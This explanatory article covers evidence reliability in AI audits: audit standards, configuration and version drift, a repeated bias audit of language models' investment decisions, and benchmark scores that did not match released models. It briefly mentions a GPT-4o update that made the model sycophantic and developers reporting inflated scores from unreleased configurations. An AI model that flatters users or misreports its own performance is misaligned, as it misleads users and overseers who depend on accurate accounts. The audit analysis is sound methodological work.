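# Undated documents, screenshots and summaries as evidence in AI audits

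## What is an AI audit, and what makes evidence reliable?

In an AI audit, an auditor checks claims about an AI system, or about the organisation behind it, against stated criteria. The auditor is someone who did not make the claims. A claim might be that a chatbot refuses to help build weapons, that a hiring tool scores men and women alike, or that a company tests every new version before selling it. The criteria can come from a law, a technical standard, a contract or the company's own published policy. Auditors call the organisation they examine the auditee.

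Large developers keep internal audit teams, and companies that want an outside opinion hire audit or consulting firms. Specialist evaluators test models for dangerous abilities or bias, and regulators investigate under legal powers. Diakopoulos, who writes on AI accountability, argued in *Auditing AI Behavior* (2026) that the choice of auditor matters mainly because it affects independence. Diakopoulos would rather call a check by the product's own team an "evaluation" or "assurance" exercise, and thinks an internal audit is worth only as much as the power and independence of the unit that carries it out.

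Auditors may look at the model alone, at the product that contains it, or at how an organisation governs both. To audit a model, they usually send it many inputs and look for patterns in the outputs. Governance audits rely more on interviews and documents to establish who knew what and when. Until a system is deployed, auditors can only test it under the use they expect and can't examine what it did in actual use.

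What auditors can find out depends on their access. Diakopoulos treats black-box access, meaning the ability to send inputs and read outputs, as the bare minimum. White-box access adds the model's parameters, source code and training procedures, and it is especially helpful for some questions, such as whether further training removes a model's refusals. Auditors may also need access to more than one company, because many firms build products on a model that another firm developed. Auditors depend on documents for whatever they cannot examine directly.

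The most common of these is the model card, a short document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A system card is usually longer and covers the whole product, including safety measures and testing before launch, though developers use the two names loosely. An evaluation report describes one set of tests and their results. A log is a file that software writes as it runs, typically with one timed entry per event, and a transcript is the full text of an exchange between a user and the system.

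All of these describe some particular system, and a brand name does not pin down which. A release is one particular version of an AI system as people use it, and it has several parts:

- the model weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training;
- the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places ahead of each conversation;
- filters, separate programs that block or alter what goes in or comes out;
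- tools, such as web search or the ability to run code;
- settings, for example how much randomness goes into the choice of words;
- the serving software that runs the model and passes text to and from it.

Companies often change these parts, and a change to any of them can change the system's behaviour. For example, a model may answer a question on Tuesday that a filter blocked on Monday, even though its weights are the same.

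### Records, summaries and representations

A hypothetical company sells a chatbot to pharmacies and claims that the chatbot declines to recommend doses of prescription drugs. An auditor might receive three different kinds of evidence for this claim.

Evidence in an AI audit can be an underlying record, a summary or a representation. An underlying record is whatever a person or program captured when the event happened, such as the transcript a company's test program saved at 14:02 on 3 March, when it asked the company's chatbot how much warfarin to take. A summary is any later account of the records, such as a slide with the line "declined 98% of 1,000 dosing requests". A representation is a formal statement by the auditee that something is so, such as a letter in which the chief technology officer confirms that the company tested the release now on sale.

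A record can be incomplete or forged, but it is as close to the event as anyone will get. The slide already depends on people's decisions, including which 1,000 requests to use and whether "ask your pharmacist, though most adults start on 5 mg" counts as declining. The letter adds no information about the test, but it names a person who will have to answer for the statement if it is false. Model cards and system cards are mostly summaries, with some representations mixed in. An evaluation report is also a summary, unless it comes with the raw outputs.

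For each item an auditor also wants the provenance: where it came from, who has handled it, and what they changed on the way.

### How financial auditors judge evidence

The most developed account of how to weigh such material comes from financial auditing. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for auditors of listed companies, and *AS 1105* is its standard on audit evidence. The standard does not bind AI auditors, but they face much the same difficulty as financial auditors because both are outsiders who have to reach a conclusion about an organisation largely from material it controls.

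Auditors need enough evidence (the standard's term is "sufficiency"), and it has to be both relevant and reliable. They need more evidence when the risk is higher, and less corroboration when the evidence they already hold is better. But more evidence of the same kind cannot make up for its poor quality. If the pharmacy company's sales staff picked the screenshots, two hundred reveal little more about the chatbot's refusals than twenty, because the staff's selection biases both sets.

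Relevance is how closely the evidence matches the claim. It depends partly on timing. A refusal test from March applies to the March release, and if the company replaced that model in June, the result is weak evidence about July. Relevance also depends on the level of detail. An overall refusal rate of 98% cannot confirm or refute a claim about requests involving children's doses, or requests in Polish, if it pools those requests with all the others.

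The PCAOB adds a condition about the direction of testing. An auditor looking for overstatement has to start from different records than one looking for understatement. Suppose the pharmacy company reports four incidents in which its chatbot did recommend a dose. An auditor who pulls the four files and confirms each one has shown that the company did not invent incidents, but the concern is that it left some out. To find an unreported incident, the auditor has to start with the raw conversation logs or customers' complaints and check whether the incidents there appear on the company's list.

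Reliability depends on where the evidence came from and how the auditor got it. Evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone, so a model supplier's record of which model answered a request should outweigh the chatbot company's recollection. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is also more reliable than secondhand evidence. For example, asking the live chatbot dosing questions is better than reading about someone else's attempt. An outsider's evidence still needs careful reading if it comes with restrictions or disclaimers, such as a testing firm's note that the developer chose which version the firm could test.

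The company's own information is also more reliable when the company has effective controls over it. If any engineer can delete entries from the conversation log, the log deserves less weight than one that only a separate team can change. Original documents are more reliable than photocopies or documents that have been filmed, digitised or otherwise converted, whose reliability depends on the controls over the conversion. A log entry is therefore more reliable than a screenshot of it. However, an exact copy of a digital log loses nothing, so the distinction between originals and copies is less useful for AI records. The part of the rule that mainly applies to them is the one about conversion, which covers who converted the record, with what, and who looked after the result.

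The PCAOB has a firmer rule for information that the company itself produced, which is most of what an AI auditor sees. The auditor should test the information's accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over both, and should judge whether it is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. To test the accuracy of the spreadsheet behind the 98% figure, the auditor compares some of its rows with the saved transcripts to see whether the chatbot really declined. To test completeness, the auditor checks that no conversations are missing, which requires knowing how many the test program ran. If it ran 1,150 and the spreadsheet has 1,000 rows, somebody has to account for the other 150. If all 150 were failures, the refusal rate falls from 98% to about 85%, even though every row in the spreadsheet is accurate.

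Observation and inquiry are both common ways of gathering evidence, and both have limits. Observation, or watching other people carry out a process, is evidence only about the time the auditor is watching, and people may behave differently when watched. If the chatbot declines six dosing requests in a demonstration, that is evidence about that session. Staff who escalate every flagged conversation while the auditor sits beside them may be less careful in other weeks. Inquiry, or asking questions, is weaker still, because answers from company staff alone are not enough to conclude that a control works. If the head of safety says the team tests every release, the auditor needs to see test records for at least some releases. Putting the answer in a signed letter makes it easier to hold someone to it later, but the letter is still only the company's own claim.

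Auditors also have to deal with conflicting evidence. If the pharmacy company's system card describes the chatbot as having no web access but the log contains web searches, the auditor has to find out why and consider what else in the system card might be wrong.

Ideas borrowed from financial auditing do not fit AI audits perfectly. Financial auditors work from a standard list of what a company asserts when it publishes accounts, such as that the assets exist, the transactions are all recorded and the values are right. The accounts also cover a fixed period. A claim like "Our chatbot is safe" has no such list or period, so an AI auditor has to settle what the claim means and which release it covers before judging whether evidence is relevant.

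### Electronic files and the presumption that documents are genuine

The PCAOB recently added paragraph .10A to AS 1105. It covers electronic information that the company receives from an outside party and passes to the auditor, such as cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders. For the pharmacy company, the equivalent would be a usage file it downloaded from its model supplier, or a testing firm's results that it forwards by email. Files like these look independent, but the company has handled them. Under .10A, the auditor should find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it, including any changes it made. The auditor should then test the file for modifications, or test the controls that would prevent them. One way to test the file would be to get a second copy directly from the supplier and compare the two.

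The paragraph applies to audits of fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. Three months before that date, the PCAOB softened it in its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). The board undertook not to penalise auditors who skip the separate testing, provided they conclude that there is no more than a remote chance that the information was modified enough to make it unreliable. They must still understand where the information came from and how it was handled. Few AI auditors seem likely to find the chance that low for a results file on which a product launch depends, since anyone can edit such a file and the developer has a motive to do so.

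The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is the international counterpart of the PCAOB. Auditors use its standards in more than 130 jurisdictions, according to its fact sheet *The Auditor's Responsibilities Relating to Fraud in an Audit of Financial Statements*. The IAASB (2026) published a draft revision of ISA 500, its standard on audit evidence, on 5 August, with comments due by 15 December 2026. It aims to finalize the text in the last quarter of 2027, according to its work plan (IAASB, 2026), so the details may still change.

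*IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), published by Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, summarises the changes. At present, auditors must "consider" whether information is relevant and reliable. The draft would require them to evaluate it, and to support their view of its reliability by testing controls or by some other procedure. It also divides reliability into five attributes: accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias, and credibility. The auditor picks the ones that matter for the purpose at hand. Authenticity is the first concern with a transcript that an angry customer sends in. It is hardly an issue with the 98% slide, because nobody doubts that the company made it, so the main concerns are completeness and bias.

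The draft is based on what board papers from the AUASB (2026) call an input-output model, in which information is an input that becomes audit evidence only after the auditor has applied procedures to it. Under this model, a system card that an auditor has only received and filed is not yet audit evidence.

Auditing standards also address how far an auditor may assume that a document is what it appears to be. The IAASB's older fraud standard, ISA 240, contained a sentence that let auditors accept records as genuine unless they had reason to think otherwise. The revised ISA 240, which takes effect for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, omits it. IAASB staff explained in *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) that the sentence risked undermining the duty to investigate suspicious documents and repeated a general principle in another standard, ISA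 200. The presumption therefore remained in ISA 200 after the revision. The AUASB reports that the August 2026 draft would remove the wording from ISA 200 as well, while making clear that auditors need not consider the authenticity of every document.

Under the revised standard, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) reproduces, auditors must investigate further if something leads them to believe that a document may not be authentic, or that someone changed its terms without telling them. They do not have to run procedures designed to find signs of either problem. The standard's examples of warning signs include serial numbers out of sequence, missing information that ought to be there, and an electronic file last edited after the date on which it was supposedly final. In an AI audit, gaps in the numbering of test runs would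 be a reason to ask questions, as would an evaluation report edited a week after the launch it was meant to precede. The auditor could then contact the testing firm directly or bring in an expert. An authentic document can still be out of date, however. For example, a model card may be unchanged since the company issued it in March but describe weights that the company stopped using in June.

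## Why must a document be tied to the release in use?

A test report with no date or version number doesn't show which system it describes or whether anyone still uses that system. Suppose the pharmacy company gives its auditor a PDF titled "Safety evaluation" that includes the 98% refusal rate but not the model, system prompt or test date. The auditor then puts a hundred dosing questions to the live chatbot, which declines only 80. The original test may have been wrong, the auditor may count refusals differently, or the company may have changed the chatbot since. Without knowing what the company tested, the auditor cannot tell whether the claim was false or is now out of date.

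A date narrows this down but does not settle it, since a company may run several releases in one month.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split any safety claim about a hosted AI system into two assertions. The first is that a tested configuration had a certain property. The second is that people who use the system under the same name today reach that configuration. They call a claim "unbound" when a later reader has no reliable way to recover the configuration behind it. An unbound claim may well be true of the configuration that was tested, but nobody can use it to judge the system they are using. Makers of ordinary software mostly avoid this problem because their published security warnings list the affected version numbers, so anyone can check whether they have one.

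Regulators face the same difficulty. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's chatbot Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a group of US state attorneys general demanded corrections. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem. That makes it hard to establish what went wrong, and hard for xAI to prove that the fix worked.

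### Configuration drift, version drift and product drift

Configuration drift occurs when the parts around a model's weights change, so that the set-up an auditor examined no longer matches the one in use. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say auditors should monitor this drift continuously, because an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

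Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, drifted in this way in the spring of 2026. Users complained that its work had got worse, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, a setting that governs how long the model works on a problem, from high to medium. On 26 March, it shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction that limited the length of answers. Anthropic had undone or repaired all three changes by 20 April.

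None of these changes affected the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the models. An auditor who tested the same models through the API in those weeks would have correctly found nothing wrong with it. The instruction about length also shows that a company's test records can cover exactly the right release and still miss a change if the tests are too narrow. Anthropic had tried the instruction internally for several weeks and seen no loss of quality. It ran a broader set of evaluations only when it investigated the complaints, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

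Version drift is configuration drift in which a provider changes how it delivers a model but keeps the same model identifier, the name that software uses to request the model. For example, the pharmacy company's model supplier might retune a safety filter, and the company may not know. If the company rewrites its own system prompt, that is configuration drift but not version drift, and the company knows about the change.

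Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 went through version drift in the summer of 2026. The company withdrew it in June and restored it on 1 July with a new safety classifier, a type of filter, after a report from Amazon described a way round the model's safeguards. Anthropic (2026) reported that the classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases and that the blocked requests go to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) notes that the weights stayed the same. Even so, a June test of how Fable 5 responds to the technique would not describe the product restored in July.

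In product drift, the provider replaces the model, retires it or redirects its name to another model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash, a model it had released eight weeks earlier, to gemini-3.8-flash. Google recorded the redirect in its changelog and explained that the older name remains available because it redirects. Customers' software would have kept working without changes. According to Facchini, Google disclosed the change only on its website, and nothing in the model's responses revealed it.

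### Why a model's name does not fix its behaviour

A provider may point a general model name, or alias, such as gpt-4o at newer models, while a dated snapshot such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 is meant to stay fixed.

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and rolled the update back within four days. The model was labeled "GPT-4o" throughout, so, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, users could not tell which version they had, and researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

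Dated snapshots are better references, but the back-end configuration serving them can still vary. Ristea and Mavroudis studied the system fingerprint, a code that OpenAI returned with API responses to identify the back-end configuration that had served them. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 of these codes for six OpenAI model names, four of them dated snapshots. They used the same prompt, account and settings every time, so any variation had to come from OpenAI's side. Each dated snapshot returned between 37 and 163 different codes. gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 returned the most, and its most common code appeared in only 8.4% of responses.

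OpenAI has not published exactly what goes into the code, and a new one may reflect only a change of hardware, so the 163 codes cannot be counted as 163 different behaviours. The result does rule out using the code as proof that two tests reached the same set-up. OpenAI has also deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API, so auditors are losing even this limited evidence.

One name can also lead to different models on the same day. When Fable 5 first went on sale in June 2026, Anthropic's classifiers screened prompts for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI engineering. Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts in Anthropic's own apps, while API customers got a refusal unless they had chosen to have Opus 4.8 answer instead. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The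 Batch, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

The choice made a large difference to some scores. The testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused, and at 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Both figures are correct, but a table that labels either one simply "Claude Fable 5" is of little use because it omits how refusals were handled. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic also covertly limited the model's use for AI research at launch, then withdrew the policy by the next day after protests. Evaluators who tested those abilities on the first day would have had no reason to suspect the limits.

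The company hosting a model also matters, because several companies may serve the same one. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI found that the choice of API provider caused more variation in test results than any other factor it examined, including prompt wording.

### One audit, repeated after a year

Facchini, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich, measured what happens when an auditor repeats an audit a year later. In the audit, a language model acted as a venture capital investor. It received a startup's pitch and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros.

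Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same and only the founder changed. The founder's name signalled gender and one of six origin groups. The university was either an elite one (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). The combinations came to 216 profiles, and each model assessed every profile 25 times, for 5,400 calls per run.

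Facchini ran this audit on three occasions:

- on 14 September 2025, with four models;
- on 14 September 2026, with six models;
- on 18 and 19 October 2026, with six models again, but now on six different pitches, one of which was the original.

The total was 248,400 calls. The main measure was the elite premium, or how much more money founders from elite universities received. Facchini expressed it as Cohen's d, which is the difference between the average amounts for the two groups, divided by the standard deviation of the amounts:

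d = (average for elite founders − average for other founders) / standard deviation

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Facchini does not argue that the premium is unfair, since education is not a protected characteristic. The premium suited the study because it was large enough to distinguish from random variation and appeared in every model.

Of the four models from 2025, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under its old name in September 2026. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 163 codes for this dated snapshot between Facchini's two tests. The prompts in both years were identical to the byte, but the elite premium fell from d = 0.47 to d = 0.37, or from about €17,000 to about €13,000. In 2025, founders with French names received more than founders with White American names (d = 0.30), but a year later that difference had vanished. The penalty for a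 Chinese university shrank by 60%, and the penalty for a British university by 79%.

The strength of the evidence that the elite premium fell depends on the unit of analysis. If each call counts as a separate observation, the fall is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.029 after correction for testing nine effects at once. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed.) But the thousands of calls used only 36 names, and the model may have responded to quirks of particular names. Facchini's stricter test treats the name as the unit, and there the corrected p-value is 0.585, which is no evidence of a fall. The joint result for all nine effects does pass the stricter test, with a p-value of 0.005, so it is safe to conclude that the snapshot's overall pattern of bias changed. An auditor would have recorded the drop from 0.47 to 0.37, but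 that drop is weak evidence on its own.

A model's results can also vary from one run to the next when the model itself hasn't changed. When Facchini repeated the test on gpt-4.1 in October 2026, the premium was 0.38, almost exactly the September figure, which suggests that this model is fairly steady. Others were less steady over the same five weeks. The premium rose from 0.71 to 0.88 for Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's premium had moved nearly as much within a single run in September, so Facchini attributed the fall to instability rather than drift. Facchini repeated the test only once on each model, so the normal variation between runs is unknown, and it would take several more repeats to say how unusual a shift of 0.10 is.

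Another weakness of the first wave of data, from 2025, is that Facchini's software did not log which model served each response. For the other three models, the providers' billing records roughly agree with the study's own records. OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the evidence that gpt-4.1 produced the 2025 answers is that the program requested it. Readers also cannot tell from the answers whether OpenAI changed how it served the model (version drift) or quietly put a different model behind the name (product drift). Facchini claims only that the responses returned under that name had changed.

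### What happened to the other models

By the second audit, the other three models were no longer available, at least through the route Facchini had used. Facchini compared each of the four original models' results with those of a successor from the same developer.

| Developer | Model tested in 2025 | What happened to it | Successor tested in September 2026 | Elite premium, original | Elite premium, successor |
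|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Still available; OpenAI plans to shut it down on 14 January 2027 | gpt-5.6-sol | €12,966 (d = 0.37), from the 2026 retest | €24,987 (d = 0.34) |
| Google | gemini-2.0-flash | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | gemini-3.7-flash | €32,141 (d = 0.42) | €21,051 (d = 0.41) |
| Mistral | mistral-large-2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | mistral-large-2512 | €24,084 (d = 0.23) | €19,691 (d = 0.51) |
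| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1 | The hosting company Together AI withdrew it from the service Facchini used on 14 May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | €31,421 (d = 0.24) | €75,055 (d = 0.77) |

In all four pairs, the successor's nine effects, taken jointly, differed significantly from the original's. For the elite premium alone, only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction for all the comparisons. The Mistral row shows the risk of carrying a single number forward to a new release. Mistral's d more than doubled while the gap in euros shrank slightly, because d divides the gap by the variation in amounts, and the new model's amounts varied much less.

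DeepSeek's premium for elite founders changed in both size and form between releases. The original model funded elite founders only 7 percentage points more often than others, but gave those it funded about €30,000 more than other funded founders. The successor funded elite founders 33 points more often, while the gap in amount among funded founders fell to about €9,400. An auditor who repeated last year's test on the successor and looked only at the amounts funded founders received would have reported a large improvement.

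Only the OpenAI comparison took place on a single day. In the other three pairs, a year separates the two measurements, so the new model's effect is mixed up with whatever else changed in that time.

### Notice periods and contracts

To see whether a company that uses a model could find out in time that its audit is about to expire, Facchini reviewed the public documentation, policies and terms of the five developers in the study and of Together AI, as they stood on 29 October 2026, and coded 43 passages.

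For models on general release, OpenAI and Mistral state a notice period of six months before retirement. Anthropic states 60 days and Together AI two to three weeks, while Google states no period for its stable versions. All the stated periods are shorter than the year between Facchini's first two audits, and shorter than the year for which New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit of hiring software. In the two cases where Facchini could compare stated and actual notice, the company gave less than it had stated. Mistral gave three months' notice for mistral-large-2411, and OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 three months later. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason.

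Facchini found no clause in the providers' contracts that promises to keep a particular model stable or to announce changes to it, and all the contracts let the provider change or discontinue the service. Notice periods appear mostly in documentation, which the provider can edit at any time. Four of the six companies offer model names that are supposed to stay fixed. Only Anthropic promises this without restrictions on the model itself, but its promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI warns that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this may change the output of an unchanged model.

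An auditor can often date product drift, because shutdowns and redirects appear on web pages. Version drift is harder to date. Providers admit in general terms that it happens, but Facchini found no document that placed such a change in the period when gpt-4.1's results shifted.

A test result can go out of date within weeks. Facchini tested gemini-3.7-flash on 14 September 2026, and 24 days later Google was redirecting requests for that name to another model. Facchini then tested gemini-3.8-flash under its own name and found an elite premium of 0.61, compared with 0.41 for its predecessor.

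Facchini coded the documents alone, with help from a language model, so there is no second reader's judgement to compare with Facchini's. Large customers may also have negotiated private contracts with better terms.

### How much of the old audit survived

Despite this turnover, old audits keep some value, because the direction of the bias did not change. Elite founders came out ahead in all 16 runs on the original pitch, across five developers and 13 months. In October 2026, Facchini tested six models on six pitches and found a statistically significant premium in 33 of the 36 combinations. All three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol. An investment fund that took the September 2025 audit as a warning that language models favour elite universities would still have been right a year later, but it would have been wrong to quote the size of the effect or to assume that the bias still affected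 only the amount, not the decision to invest.

Facchini builds a theory on this contrast, in which the bias is shared by a whole class of models and persists, while the evidence applies to only one model and expires. Facchini acknowledges working out most of the hypotheses only after collecting the data from the first two dates, so those results fit the theory but do not test it. Facchini did fix the direction of one prediction, that the premium would hold across different pitches, in a dated plan on 18 October 2026, before the last wave began.

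Findings about language models also often weaken or disappear in later models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. They found that 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger. For instance, researchers found in 2023 that 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake, but recent models rarely invent any.

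The findings that had expired were mostly failures of ability that newer models no longer show, such as miscounting letters. Those that lasted were mostly about preferences and judgement, such as models favouring their own output when they act as judges. A preference for founders from Harvard seems to belong with the second group. If that pattern holds, an old audit of a model's leanings deserves more weight than an old audit of what it can do. That would be a problem for safety testing, much of which concerns what a model can do. For example, an old report that a model could not help with a cyberattack is probably among the documents that go out of date fastest.

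Facchini proposes auditing classes of models instead of single ones, attaching a record of the model version to every response, and repeating the audit when the model changes instead of at fixed intervals. Brundage and colleagues make a proposal similar to the last one, that audit findings should lapse when their stated assumptions stop holding.

Auditing a class of models makes sense for a bias they all share, but an auditor can only know that they share it after testing many of them, and a class-wide audit would not help with a flaw in one release. Of the proposals, the version record would take the fewest resources, and it would have filled the gap in Facchini's own 2025 data. It must include more than the model's name, because the results for Claude Fable 5.1 shifted in five weeks while the name in the responses stayed the same. Facchini would add a fingerprint of the serving set-up.

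Facchini suggests that a changed fingerprint should be one of the triggers for repeating an audit. But OpenAI's existing fingerprints changed so often in Ristea and Mavroudis's data that a company using gpt-4.1 would have had to audit continuously under this rule. The proposal needs either a fingerprint that changes only when something relevant to behaviour does, or a small routine test to determine whether a full audit is worth the money. It also needs providers to announce changes, which the notice periods show they do not reliably do.

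### When the tested version was not the released version

Sometimes the evidence never described the released product, whereas in the cases so far it was accurate at first and later became outdated. The best-known example is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025. Meta's launch text, reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison, advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The score belonged to an "experimental chat version". The Maverick that people could download was a different model, and LMArena later ranked it below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as AiNews reported.

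Meta replied that the experimental model was a version optimised for chat, that it tries out many variants, and that it had now released the open version for developers to customise. heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena had no specific rule against customised models and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry "Experimental". LMArena's operators nevertheless wrote, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised to appeal to human voters, and they changed their policies. Meta also denied reports that it had artificially boosted its scores, but *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later conceded that the company had "fudged" the results.

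The launch text had the word "experimental" next to the score, but anyone who copied the score into a table under "Llama 4 Maverick" would have lost that word.

OpenAI's o3 is a less clear-cut case. In December 2024 the company announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, when most rival models solved about 2%. On 18 April 2025 Epoch AI, which curates the benchmark, published its own test of the o3 that customers could use, which scored about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* explains that the December model was a prerelease version.

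Epoch offered several possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used more computing power per question or better supporting software. The two results may also have come from different sets of problems, OpenAI's from an earlier set of 180 and Epoch's from a later set of 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the prerelease model on its own benchmark, stated that the public o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said at the announcement that o3 got past 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with far more computation per question. Business Ghana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that the December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. OpenAI had therefore published a fair estimate of what customers would get, but its headline figure was the higher one.

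The cause is clearer in a smaller case from September 2026, because OpenAI itself explained it. In the launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the company listed scores for its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on an internal version of ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. Sol's score was 5.5% in the first version of the post and 11.5% in later ones. OpenAI told Forlini that the higher figure reflected a reasoning level that it does not sell for Sol, and that it was looking into restoring the lower one. The error made Astra's lead over Sol look smaller, but it still matters to a security auditor because Sol scored 11.5% at a setting that customers, including any attackers among them, could not use.

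Forlini found this change, one of several, by comparing archived copies of the post. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, was 4.2% in copies made up to 3.11 pm on 3 September. It was 2% in the copy from 5.20 pm and back at 4.2% by the next day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the supporting software and the run. It said it had made corrections so that the figures would be its best estimate of the performance available to users. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that late changes like this are not unusual, but that he thought companies should report what they had changed. An auditor who cites such a page needs a saved copy with the time on it, because the page showed two different hallucination rates on the same day.

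Astra's best-known score raises a related problem, although every test used the same weights. OpenAI advertised 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported both that figure and 62.7%. The scores differed because of the harness, the software around the model that passes it each task and manages what it remembers. The 62.7% came from ARC Prize's standard harness, in which the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The harness used for the 99.9% preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories.

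OpenAI replied that the harness, the reasoning level and other factors affect results. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that any developer can use the same features through OpenAI's API, which makes this different from a version nobody can buy. But a customer who does not build in those features is using a different release from the one that scored 99.9%. Many reports also compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

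Cases like these attract attention and may not be typical. Epoch AI ran GPQA, the science test mentioned above, on leading models released between 2023 and 2025 and compared its results with the developers' reported scores. Most of the reported scores were close to Epoch's, and it concluded that systematic exaggeration is rare. But GPQA is easy to repeat because a model only has to answer written questions. When a score depends on a harness, a compute budget or a filter, as in most of the cases above, the tested release can differ from the one on sale in many more ways.

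## What does a screenshot prove?

Suppose the pharmacy company sends its auditor a screenshot of its chatbot. A user has asked how much warfarin to take, and the chatbot has replied, "I can't recommend a dose. Please ask your pharmacist." Even if the image is genuine, the auditor can't tell from it:

- what came earlier in the conversation, where the user may have told the chatbot to refuse, or the chatbot may have named a dose just above the top of the image;
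- which system prompt the company was using;
- which model identifier the software requested;
- what the settings were, including the amount of randomness;
- when the exchange took place;
- whose account it was, since a staff account may have filters that customers don't have;
- how many times somebody asked before getting this answer.

A good log entry for the exchange would supply most of this, but not the number of attempts. To count those, the auditor also needs the entries for all the other conversations.

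A screenshot of a settings page shows one moment, whereas an audit usually covers a period. If the page shows "Dosing filter: on", the company may have switched the filter on that morning, or the page may belong to a test system that no customer uses. Similarly, a test dashboard full of green ticks usually shows only the latest run, and someone may have deleted the tests that failed last week. To cover the period, the auditor needs the history of changes to the setting and the results of every test run.

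A screenshot can have three faults: missing context; selection, where someone has picked a genuine image because it looks good or bad; and forgery, where the exchange never happened as shown. Each needs a different check. For example, the preference in AS 1105 for originals over converted copies helps against forgery but not selection, since sales staff can pick original log entries as easily as screenshots.

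### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose the chatbot wrongly gives out a dose 70% of the time. The chance that it does so five times in a row is 0.7^5, or about 17%. An employee who tries five times therefore has about an 83% chance of getting at least one answer without a dose, which they can screenshot.

Selection can also make a good system look bad. If a chatbot fails once in 1,000 requests on average, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 requests is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A popular product gets that many very quickly, and a customer who sees a failure may well post it.

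The screenshot of the failure is stronger evidence than the screenshot of the refusal, though. If genuine, it disproves the claim that the chatbot never recommends doses, whereas a genuine refusal shows only that the chatbot doesn't fail every time.

Clean answers do carry some weight when nobody has picked them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean answers in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

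upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A single clean answer rules out very little, even if it was chosen honestly. When a larger number of independent trials, n, produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

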